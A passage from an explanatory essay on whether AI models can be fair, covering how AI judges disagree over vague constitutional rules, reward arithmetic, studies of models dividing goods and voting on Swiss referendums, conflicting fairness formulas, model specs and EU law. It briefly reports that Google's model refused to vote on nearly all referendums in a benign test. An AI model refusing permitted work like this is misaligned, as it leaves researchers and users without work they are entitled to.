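For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The rule that divided them most required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination." It split the judges in more than 85 percent of the conversations, or 94 percent according to the study's appendix. The appendix figure and the rule's average entropy of 0.81 together imply a three-to-two split in about half of the conversations and a four-to-one split in about two fifths. A rule against torture, slavery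 and cruelty split the judges in only 24 percent.

Much of the judges' disagreement may have been about whether the rule applied, rather than about what fairness means. They had to answer yes or no and couldn't say that the rule was irrelevant. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and the chatbot replies with a formula. Even if two judges shared a theory of fairness, a strict one could say the reply breaks the rule because it doesn't mention equality or fair treatment, and a lenient one could say it complies because nothing in it is unfair.

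In the same study, researchers gave one of the Alibaba models 12 different instructions for interpreting each rule. Its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed, and the entropy across instructions never rose above 0.03, the lowest figure for any of the 56 rules. Yet the five judges, including this one, disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other. This fits the explanation that each model has its own habit for handling rules that have little to do with the conversation. It doesn't rule out deeper differences between the models, which would show up mainly in the few conversations about dividing something.

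Even a disagreement about relevance matters for training, because switching judges would change which answers are rewarded under the same constitution. He and colleagues didn't train new models on these verdicts, so they couldn't measure how far the models' behavior would have diverged.

### Interpretive instructions and rewritten rules

He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from courts, which have long had to apply vague laws. The first is to give every judge instructions for interpreting a rule, and they adapted 12 from principles that American lawyers use. One is to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another is to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the text.

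All 12 instructions reduced average disagreement over the equality rule, measured as entropy, but most only slightly. Telling judges to stick to the rule's words lowered the entropy from 0.81 to 0.79, and telling them to serve its purpose lowered it to 0.75. The most effective instruction was to treat anything the rule doesn't list as deliberately left out, which lowered it to 0.55. Since the entropy of one conversation can't exceed 0.97, an average of 0.55 means the judges still disagreed in at least 57 percent of conversations. Although telling judges to serve the purpose reduced disagreement over the equality rule, it slightly increased disagreement over a rule about preferring human control.

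The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. The researchers tried this on five rules, not including the one about equality. They looked for wording that would lead a single judge to the same verdict under all 12 interpretive instructions. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and similar cruelty. The best revision prohibited responses that "promote or condone" it, and average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. The other four rules improved by similar amounts, and most of the seven people who compared these revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning.

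But the new rule on torture requires less. A reply about spreadsheets neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it plainly complies with it. Developers could make the same change to the equality rule by writing that a response must not treat anyone unfairly. Judges would then probably agree about the spreadsheet reply, but they would still have to decide whether taking 50 from Ana treats her unfairly.

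Some of the automatic revisions went badly wrong. One method turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among judges is also a limited goal, because judges may consistently read a rule in a way its writers didn't intend. Entropy would be zero whether all five judges followed Rawls or all five followed Nozick.

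### Training on people's ratings

Developers can also ask people to compare answers. Suppose answer E says that equal incomes are fair for Ana and Ben, and answer L says that it is fair to leave Ana's income alone. Of the people who rate the two answers, 55 percent call E fairer and 45 percent call L fairer. Developers usually summarize such ratings by fitting a reward, a single number for each answer. A common formula is

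share who prefer E = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of E − reward of L))

For the share to be 55 percent, the reward of E has to exceed the reward of L by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The gap is small because opinion is almost evenly divided.

Developers then train the model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty keeps the model from chasing the reward into strange or repetitive answers. If training works perfectly, the result is

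new odds of E = old odds of E × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the old odds were 1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the new odds are e^2.0, or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives answer E about 88 percent of the time. Answer L, which 45 percent of raters preferred, appears only 12 percent of the time. A weight of 0.05 would raise E's share to about 98 percent, while a weight of 1 would leave it at 55 percent, the same as among the raters. The penalty weight strongly affects how often the minority's view appears, although developers may choose it for technical reasons unrelated to fairness.

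The reward also can't show why the raters were divided. It would be the same whether every rater found the question difficult and leaned slightly toward E, or 55 percent were convinced egalitarians and 45 percent convinced followers of Nozick. Some raters who chose E may be meritocrats who think Ana was just lucky and would have chosen L if they had known more about her work.

The same arithmetic applies if an AI judge supplies the preferences. Some developers have let members of the public propose principles for a constitution, but a judge still has to apply them. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that a model trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice."

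Raters may also prefer answers that don't take sides. Neuman worries that training rewards answers that sound calm and institutional, acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise. Neuman also worries that a single moderate answer can hide how people's views cluster. A model that recommended the moderate tax as a compromise would sound reasonable, but only one of the four citizens wants that scheme.

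### How models divide goods

Researchers have also tested finished models by asking them to divide things fairly. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire to compare the models with people. In each problem, a few people value several indivisible goods differently, and some problems also include money. The researchers added a simpler example with two people and three goods, which the first person values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25. A good can be left unassigned.

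| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal value |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The most for whoever has less |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |

The equal division leaves both people worse off than any other division would, just as equal incomes leave Ana and Ben worse off than the high tax. People answering the 2007 questionnaire often chose equality anyway, and 33 percent proposed the perfectly equal division in one problem where it had no other advantage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed it once in 100 attempts, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta never did. People also used money to even out differences, which the models rarely managed. The models more often found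 divisions that were efficient or that left nobody envious.

Those results suggest that the models gave equality less weight than people did. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose the equal one. Both chose it from the menu more than 80 percent of the time in the problem where GPT-4o had proposed it only once in 100 attempts. The Google and Meta models almost never chose it.

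The most likely explanation is that equal divisions are hard to find. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which seldom produces equality, and they often made mistakes when comparing values. Telling the models to care about equality didn't help much. GPT-4o then found an equal division in about 17 percent of attempts, and the others did worse. Models have become much better at arithmetic since 2024, so newer ones might find on their own the equal divisions that these models chose from a menu.

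Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to increase people's total welfare instead of distributing benefits equally. The models followed a particular criterion most reliably when the researchers stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness." When the researchers included the word, the models mixed the criterion with notions of fairness they already had.

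### Is my share fair?

In these studies, the model divided goods among other people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each model a share and asked whether it was acceptable. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates who have found ten items, which it values at $236 in total. It gets a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to it. This is more than a quarter of the total, $59, so its share is proportional. But if another pirate gets the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, worth $101 to the model, the division isn't envy-free, because the model values that pirate's share more than its own.

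The study gave the models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Models and people ranked the standards similarly, but the models were stricter. Among divisions that gave a proportional share or met a somewhat weaker standard, people accepted 80 percent when they could see only their own share, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33 percent. When they could see everyone's share, people accepted 86 percent and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. Most models, however, accepted almost every division that was free of envy.

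A model that applies fairness strictly can be a poor negotiator for its user. When goods are indivisible, a division free of envy may not exist, so a model that holds out for one could reject an offer its user would have accepted. Han and colleagues also found that people sometimes agreed to a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

The criterion also depended on the question. Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which another AI model classified. When these models were shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they were shown every share and how the other pirates valued them, and were asked whether their own was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When they were asked whether to keep their share or swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division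 was free of envy. So a model may apply a different standard when an official asks whether 65 is acceptable for Ben than when the official asks whether Ben should trade places with Ana.

Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers to make them answer more like people. One improved mainly by copying the most common human answer, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The first result is similar to what happened to the raters who preferred L, because a model that usually gives the majority's answer will match many people's judgments without showing that people disagree.

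None of the standards in this study takes account of need, merit or how someone acquired the goods, and the pirates simply found the treasure. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would decide between Ben's need and Ana's claim to what she earned.

### Taxes, inequality and political slant

Tests of how models judge economic policies come closer to that choice. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to evaluate policies that differed in several respects at once. Most of them gave more weight to high growth, low unemployment and low inequality than to low inflation and low debt. This shows that most of the models prefer less inequality, but not how much income they would take from Ana to reduce it.

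Many studies have found that language models lean left on political questionnaires. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether this carries over to actual decisions. First, 66 models completed a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, with questions such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Their answers tended to match those of left-wing parties most and right-wing parties least. Then nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, voted yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums based on the official summaries. Google's model refused to vote on nearly all of them in the main test, which left eight models.

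In the referendums, most of the eight agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. On the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but in the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Some of this change may come from the answer format, because the questionnaire had four answers to choose from and the referendums only two. The referendums also covered topics from farming to civil liberties, so they don't measure attitudes to redistribution in particular.

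Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, and the French company Mistral's model rejected 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as an aversion to change. A libertarian might be pleased if Grok opposed a new tax on Ana, but Grok might equally have opposed abolishing an existing one. Mistral's model also varied by language, giving consistent answers across Switzerland's four national languages in only 50 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.4.

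These tendencies may affect people's own decisions. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that exposure to language models measurably changes how people choose to distribute things.

### Which theory produced the answer?

Suppose the model tells the official that the high tax is fair. Neuman points out that a recommendation to redistribute could have very different causes. The model could be following Rawls's difference principle, trying to raise expected welfare, showing compassion, repeating progressive arguments from its training data, or giving the kind of answer it has learned to prefer because people call it equitable. All of these could produce the same recommendation, and even much the same wording.

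The official can learn more by changing the case. Three different rules favor the high tax in the original table. One is the difference principle. Another gives each of Ben's dollars four times the weight of Ana's and chooses the highest weighted total. The third is a version of effort desert, which discards any scheme that makes both people poorer than another would and then picks the one that best matches their efforts. Small changes separate them:

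| Change to the case | Difference principle | Ben's dollars count four times | Effort desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High tax | High tax | High tax |
| A fifth scheme gives Ana 100 and Ben 64 | High tax | Fifth scheme | High tax |
| Ana works twice as hard as Ben | High tax | High tax | Moderate tax |

Neuman proposes further tests but reports no results from them. In one, the researcher tells the model that it will be one of the people affected, without saying which, and then adds that it has an equal chance of being any of them. A model that reasons like Harsanyi could change its recommendation when it is given the probabilities, while one that gives absolute priority to the worst off would not. In another, the researcher describes imaginary groups, such as Orins and Belans, instead of familiar ones. If the model's choice changes when the same groups are given familiar names, it is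 responding to the names as well as to who has less. The official could similarly call the no-tax scheme "the equitable plan" and see whether the model starts to recommend it.

Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. Hosseini and Khanna found that models often misused the definitions of fairness standards, or explained an objective in a way that didn't match the intended one. A model could therefore mention Rawls and still choose a scheme that Rawls would have rejected.

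Neuman recommends comparing the same model at different stages of training to find where a tendency comes from. If the model favors the high tax as soon as it has learned to predict text, the tendency probably comes from the writing it learned from, which overrepresents educated and English-speaking people. If the preference appears only after training on ratings, it probably comes from what the raters liked. If it appears only after constitutional training, it probably comes from the principles or the judge that applied them.

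## Can fairness be written down precisely enough for a machine to follow?

Developers who don't want raters or an AI judge to settle what "fair" means could write a better instruction. For Ana and Ben, a single sentence telling the model to choose the scheme under which the poorer person has the most would lead any competent model to pick the high tax. This instruction is precise because it replaces the word "fair" with one citizen's view of fairness, and the other three citizens would object to it. Besides writing such an instruction, developers can announce which theory of fairness they have adopted, teach the model with decided cases, leave the word vague on purpose, or have the model explain the rival views without choosing one.

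### Two exact formulas that conflict

Computer scientists have proposed many formulas for fairness, mostly for software that makes predictions about people. Suppose a court uses such software to predict which defendants the police will arrest again if the judge releases them. The judge detains everyone the software flags. The defendants fall into two groups of 100. The share who would be arrested again if released, called the base rate, is 60 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

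| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be arrested again | 60 | 30 |
| – flagged | 48 | 24 |
| – missed | 12 | 6 |
| Would not be arrested again | 40 | 70 |
| – flagged wrongly | 16 | 8 |
| – released | 24 | 62 |

The software treats the two groups equally by two measures but not by a third. It misses 20 percent of the people who would be arrested again in each group. Its precision, the share of flagged people who would be arrested again, is 75 percent in both (48 of 64 in group A and 24 of 32 in group B). But among people who would not be arrested again, it wrongly flags 40 percent in group A (16 of 40) and about 11 percent in group B (8 of 70), so these defendants are three and a half times as likely to stay in jail if they belong to group A.

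This isn't a programming mistake. For any group with base rate *b*,

false-positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too. The formula gives 1.5 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.40 for group A and about 0.43 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.11 for group B.

Suppose the developers instead make the false-positive rate 20 percent in both groups and keep the miss rate at 20 percent. The software then wrongly flags 8 people in group A and 14 in group B. Its precision becomes 86 percent in group A and 63 percent in group B, so the judge now jails people in group B on weaker evidence. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

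In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally accurate for both groups. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the bitterness of the debate partly to confusion over how people were assessing fairness. Clearer definitions would have helped, but both sides could have accepted all the figures and still disagreed about whether courts should use the scores.

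A third formula would require the software to flag the same share of each group, whereas here it flags 64 people in group A and 32 in group B. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that if men reoffend more often than women, equalizing the shares could keep women in prison longer even though they are less dangerous.

### What the choice of formula depends on

The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues argued in 2016 that people's choice between such criteria depends partly on an assumption that the data can't confirm. One assumption is that the records are accurate. Software should then treat people with the same record alike, even if it flags one group twice as often. The other is that the groups are really equal, and that any large difference in their records comes from data collection or earlier injustice. Software that flags one group twice as often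 is then repeating a distortion.

Suppose both groups commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol group A's neighborhoods twice as heavily and so make twice as many arrests there. The records would show 60 and 30, as in the table. Even if group A really does commit more crimes, we still have to ask why. Binns quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act, so we can't take them for granted when we justify a policy. If a city closed the schools and clinics in group A's neighborhoods, it helped produce the base rate it now uses to jail people. Binns thinks this history should influence the choice of formula, but admits that it may not settle which one to use.

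Views about choice and desert matter too. A luck egalitarian would ask whether defendants chose the circumstances the software uses to assess them. COMPAS didn't use race, but it did use facts people mostly don't choose, such as whether there was a lot of crime in their family or neighborhood. Even when people do choose their circumstances, it can seem wrong to hold the choice against them. Binns gives the example of someone who stays in a dangerous neighborhood to improve it.

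The right formula may also depend on what is at stake. Many people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote, because they think voting shouldn't depend on talent or effort. An airport might search every group at the same rate for the sake of social solidarity, even if their risks differ, while an insurer might set prices by risk.

A formula also needs data. The difference principle needs only the incomes in Ana and Ben's table, but effort desert and entitlement theory need facts that the table leaves out. Binns notes that the data usually lack the information relevant to what people deserve, such as their life experience and circumstances. Developers who insist on a formula may therefore end up with whichever theory is easiest to calculate.

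### Announcing one conception

A developer could write the difference principle into a model's instructions and say so publicly. Users would know what to expect, and critics could attack the principle itself instead of guessing at it from the model's answers. The principle would probably work better than the word "fair," because Cookson and colleagues found that models follow a criterion most reliably when researchers state it as a mathematical objective. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats public clarity about model behavior as a matter of fairness. This is procedural fairness, which a follower of Nozick can value as much as a follower of Rawls can.

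But openness doesn't give the developer authority. Citizens who dislike the official's tax can vote him out, but they can't vote out a company in another country whose model advises him. The developer can reply that every model acts on some conception of fairness, and that an announced one is better than a hidden one. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for letting one company choose a theory of justice for all its users.

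The developer would also have to say where the theory applies. Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's main institutions. A model that applied it to everything would give the antibiotic in Harsanyi's example to the patient with terminal cancer. To prevent this, the developer would need separate rules for medicine, essay grading and other areas, and people disagree about those rules too.

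Companies also have practical reasons to avoid taking sides. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. A company that announced it had adopted Rawls's or Nozick's theory could find it hard to sell to the US government.

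Announcing a conception of fairness works best for an organization that already has the right to decide. A charity can tell a model to award its grants to the poorest applicants, and donors who would rather reward effort can give to a different charity.

### Teaching by decided cases

Judges look at how courts decided earlier cases and try to decide the new one consistently. They seldom start with a complete theory of justice. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers, like lawmakers, must guide a powerful decision-maker through situations nobody has foreseen. A model told only to "be fair" relies on whatever it has learned about the word from its training data. Decided cases would show the model what people mean by "fair."

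Researchers at the University of Washington have begun to build such a collection. They took legal questions from an internet forum and asked experts which answer an AI model should give and what would change their minds. One question was about a legal strategy for a mobile game company, and the answer could depend on whether many of the players were children. A language model then wrote variations on each case, such as by changing someone's age, and members of the public judged the possible answers. When Caputo wrote the article, the researchers had not yet trained a model on the results.

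Caputo objects that the experts decide which features of a case can matter before the public has a say. Under Caputo's alternative, people would first choose principles, such as fairness. A model would generate possible applications of these principles, and people would say whether each one was fair and why. Cases involving several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they all picked the same outcome, the model could rely on it even though they disagreed about the reason.

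The main difficulty is that a case doesn't show which of its features mattered. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same. The boy doesn't know whether he must use his left hand, or put the hat under the seat. Suppose a model has learned from the first two of these cases and has to decide the third:

| Case | Incomes before tax | Decision |
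|---|---|---|
| Two people work equal hours, and one wins a lottery | 120 and 40 | Tax the winner |
| Two people have the same wage, and one works three times as long | 120 and 40 | No tax |
| Ana and Ben work equal hours, and buyers pay Ana three times as much | 120 and 40 | ? |

Ana is like the lottery winner if what mattered was whether the richer person had worked longer, but like the person with long hours if what mattered was whether the money was payment for work. Both rules fit all the decided cases. People could add a case about a highly paid singer, which would probably settle Ana's, but to decide it they would have to answer the question that divides the four citizens.

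The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work inspired the case-based approach, accepts that any two things are alike in countless ways, so reasoning from cases requires some view of which similarities count. But he thinks general principles are more dangerous. His example is a 1927 Supreme Court decision that allowed a state to sterilize a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes justified it by appealing to the public welfare, a principle so general that it could have justified almost anything. Sunstein thinks Holmes should have tested this principle against more modest ones that also explained the earlier cases.

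Dworkin wanted judges to bring in values from the start. A judge should reject any theory that doesn't fit the most important precedents, then choose the remaining theory that shows the law in the best moral light. Caputo similarly recommends combining cases with principles, and adding higher-order principles for conflicts, such as one that protects minorities when basic rights are at stake. This combination would probably make a model's behavior more predictable. But Dworkin's second step requires a conception of justice, so a follower of Rawls and a follower of Nozick could read the same precedents and reach opposite decisions about Ana.

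The choice of cases also matters. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't show a model how to handle hard cases. A collection of fairness cases could easily have the same problem. Almost everyone agrees that a referee shouldn't take bribes, and a model could learn many cases like that without learning how to judge whether a tax is fair.

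### Leaving the word vague

Lawmakers often use a vague word deliberately. Hart thought that people who make rules for the future don't know what will happen, or fully know what they will want when it does. A vague standard lets later decision-makers respond to circumstances the lawmakers never considered. Vagueness also helps people agree. All four citizens can sign a constitution that requires fair taxes, although none of them would sign one that required another's preferred scheme.

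Sunstein gave the best-known defense of leaving disagreements unresolved. Caputo explains that in an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. People who favor the high tax for different reasons, such as the difference principle and effort desert, can adopt it now and debate the philosophy later. This lets people live together without first refuting one another's deepest convictions.

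But this argument supports decided cases more than it supports vague words. The supporters of the high tax agree on what to do but not why, while the four citizens who sign a constitution requiring fair taxes agree on a principle but not on what to do. Sunstein also discussed the second kind of agreement and pointed out that it can help a divided country adopt a constitution. It works by leaving the decision for somebody to make later.

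In a legal system, we know who decides what "fair" means. A court hears both sides and gives its reasons, a higher court can overrule it, and a legislature that dislikes the result can often change the law. When developers tell a model to be fair, the model interprets the word in millions of private conversations, and nobody hears an appeal. Anthropic's researchers saw this problem when they trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. The model recognized harmful answers quite well, but the researchers warned that they had left the meaning of the principle to the AI system, whose interpretation would depend on its training data and probably vary by language and era.

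Companies still use vague wording. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes equal and fair treatment of all individuals in an unranked list of values to weigh, along with privacy, autonomy and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic says it uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. It also tells Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by methods widely recognized as fair, such as winning elections or building better products. That is a judgment about procedures, and people who disagree about how income should be distributed can often agree on it.

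OpenAI has been somewhat more specific. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) quotes a section of the February 2025 Model Spec headed "Uphold fairness." It told the model to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar situations. When helping people make decisions, the model was not to favor anyone because of traits such as race or sex unless the law or the context required it. Like impartiality in general, these instructions don't settle which of the four schemes to choose, because the official still has to decide whether the market value of Ana's work is relevant.

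In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness isn't one of them. As thezvi observes, few people would disagree with these values, but they often conflict.

### "Fairness" in four EU laws

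European lawmakers have had to decide whether to use the word "fairness" in binding rules. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) summarizes a study by the legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer of the role of "fairness" in four laws that apply to AI.

| Law | What "fairness" does |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Governs how organizations process personal data, not how an AI system treats people; its content remains disputed |
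| Digital Markets Act | Mainly names a policy goal, "fair markets," and adds little as a binding term |
| Digital Services Act | Never applies to an algorithm in the binding provisions, which rely on transparency, diligence and the balancing of rights |
| Artificial Intelligence Act | Appears in the recitals, the explanatory text before the binding articles, but requires nothing of AI systems or the companies that operate them |

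The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle for the Artificial Intelligence Act, but the final law doesn't contain it. Davis and Schwemer conclude that EU lawmakers dislike explicit fairness requirements in laws about AI. In an earlier version of their work, announced in the University of Copenhagen's *All is fair in AI and law?*, they argued that fair AI makes more sense as a policy ambition than as a legal standard.

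So the EU has mostly replaced the word "fairness" with narrower duties. A company can check whether it has disclosed how its system works or whether the system discriminates by sex, though the court example shows that even discrimination has several definitions. Davis and Schwemer expect that any practical content fairness acquires under the Artificial Intelligence Act will come from related duties like these or from harmonized standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to comply with the law. If it comes from standards, the engineers and officials who write them would decide part of what fairness means, with much less public attention than a parliament gets.

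### Explaining the rival views

If the official asks which scheme is fair, a model could explain what each of the four citizens would choose and why, and leave the decision to him. The large AI companies now say they want roughly this when people ask about contested politics. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive issues. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec keeps objectivity as a firm default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it infers that they want it. In an example from the document, cited in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, people who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats should still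 get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view.

It is difficult to say when an answer is neutral. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that developers could train a model to be neutral in the sense of never changing anyone's mind, but that it would have to hide good arguments from people or even lie to them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, but that developers should try to approximate it.

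Stray's own test of a neutral answer is maximum equal approval: as many people as possible on each side would say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a two-step rule. The rule first discards any answer if another would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. It then chooses the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

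They tried this on 20 divisive American issues, including taxes on the wealthy and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from posts on Reddit and generated eight answers to each, and 7,434 people rated how far they approved of the answers. Some answers were what a model gave by default, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph and acknowledged that reasonable people disagree. These are average approval scores, where 1 means that everyone strongly approved:

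| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The table shows why the rule has two steps. Grok's default answers pleased both sides almost equally, but both sides preferred answers that gave each side a paragraph. These two-sided answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues, and no other type did on more than 15 percent.

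People's approval fell by less than 10 percent, on average, when they got a two-sided answer instead of one that argued for their own side. When the researchers asked whether the answer was fair, the drop was at most 2 percent. So people who disagree about whether a tax is fair can largely agree about whether a description of the argument is fair. But on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer included the other side, and one opponent of school vouchers complained, "There are not two sides of this coin."

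### Who counts as a side

The study divided people into two sides on each issue. On taxing the wealthy, this would group citizens who want equal incomes with those who want a moderate tax, and a single paragraph could hardly represent both. But a model that described every position would produce answers too long to read. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer can describe *k* positions, it should include any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population.

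If an answer describes four positions, a group needs 25 percent of the population to be sure of a place in it. If Americans divide as they did in Harrs and Sterba's experiment, the answer would have to describe at least nine positions to guarantee egalitarians (11.9 percent) a place, and at least nineteen to guarantee libertarians (5.3 percent) one. Stray and colleagues accept that their rule represents people rather than ideas. It could therefore leave out Nozick's theory, which has had more influence on philosophers than its number of supporters would suggest.

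Another objection is that treating unequal sides equally helps the side that already has more power. If landlords and homeless people disagree about rents, an answer that both groups approve of equally might leave the landlords' advantage untouched. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its size would, that favoring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They allow that it may sometimes be better to give one side's approval more weight. The last reply is the strongest, because a developer who wanted to correct for power would first need a theory of who has too much of it, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

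### When the model has to act

Maximum equal approval tests a model's answers to questions, but the official may eventually want the model to act, for example by setting the tax and sending out the payments. The model can describe four schemes in one answer but can carry out only one. If it refuses to choose and nobody else does, Ana keeps 120 and Ben has 40. This is the outcome the entitlement theorist wanted, even though the model never endorsed his view.

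The official could choose a scheme himself and have the model carry it out. OpenAI's October 2026 document recommends something similar for models that act on a user's behalf. In an example that Clubic describes, before booking a business trip, a model proposes limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then never exceeds them, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. A model that distributes money could likewise ask which rule to follow before it starts. But someone would still have to choose a conception of fairness, and asking would only ensure that the model didn't make that choice.

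Asking works for a tax that a government sets once a year. It is less practical for a model that makes hundreds of small allocations a day, such as assigning nurses to shifts or deciding whose request to handle first. The model could instead choose a reasonable rule and report which one it used. OpenAI recommends this for helping users compare job offers. According to Infobae, the model may apply priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows its assumptions and lets the user correct them.

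Someone comparing job offers will live with the choice, but the person who makes an allocation is often not the one affected by it. If a hospital manager sees that the model assigned the Christmas shift by lottery, the manager can correct it, but the nurse who has worked three Christmases in a row may never learn that there was an alternative. A model that follows its user's intentions can still be unfair to everybody else. To protect the nurse, the hospital would have to change how it makes decisions, by publishing the rule and letting her object, rather than reword the model's instructions.

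### Asking what people pay attention to

Joe Edelman, a cofounder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, thinks that words like "fairness" are the wrong place to start. People use them to show which political side they are on, which reveals little about how they would decide anything. In 2024, Edelman and two colleagues proposed describing people's values by what they pay attention to when they make a choice. In their method, an AI interviewer asks someone how a model should respond in a difficult situation. If the person answers with a slogan, the interviewer asks what they would look for in that situation and why it matters to them. This produces a short list of things to attend to, which a model can use more directly than the slogan.

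The four citizens might produce lists like these:

- **The entitlement theorist** looks for whether Ana's buyers paid her willingly, and whether anyone is making her work for somebody else's purposes.
- **The citizen who wants a floor** looks for whether Ben can pay for a home and a doctor, and whether the country as a whole is getting richer.
- **The follower of Rawls** looks for whether the people who have least gain from the arrangement, and whether they could accept it without feeling that others were using them.
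- **The citizen who wants equal incomes** looks for whether Ana and Ben can deal with each other as equals, without one of them having to please the other.

The official learns more from these lists than from four letters that all say "choose the fair scheme." Three of the four citizens also share a worry, in different forms, about one person having power over another. A model advising the official could look for a scheme that addresses several of these concerns. It might suggest, for example, that Ben would depend less on his employer if he had savings.

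But the descriptions can contain hidden assumptions from the disputed theories. When Ana pays a tax, an entitlement theorist sees her working for somebody else's purposes, while a follower of Rawls sees her paying her share under fair rules. They can't agree on a description until they agree on whether the money was Ana's.

Edelman's method is also better suited to advice than to allocation. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can weigh a long list of considerations and reach a decision that suits them. After considering everything on all four lists, the official still has to decide how much of Ana's income should go to Ben.

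## Can opposed views of fairness be combined into one collective decision?

Suppose the official holds two votes. In the first, he asks whether the country should adopt the fair scheme, and all four citizens vote yes. In the second, he asks which scheme that is, and each scheme gets one vote. No policy has a majority, because the citizens agree only on the word "fair". To reach a decision, he needs a method of aggregation, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one collective judgment or decision.

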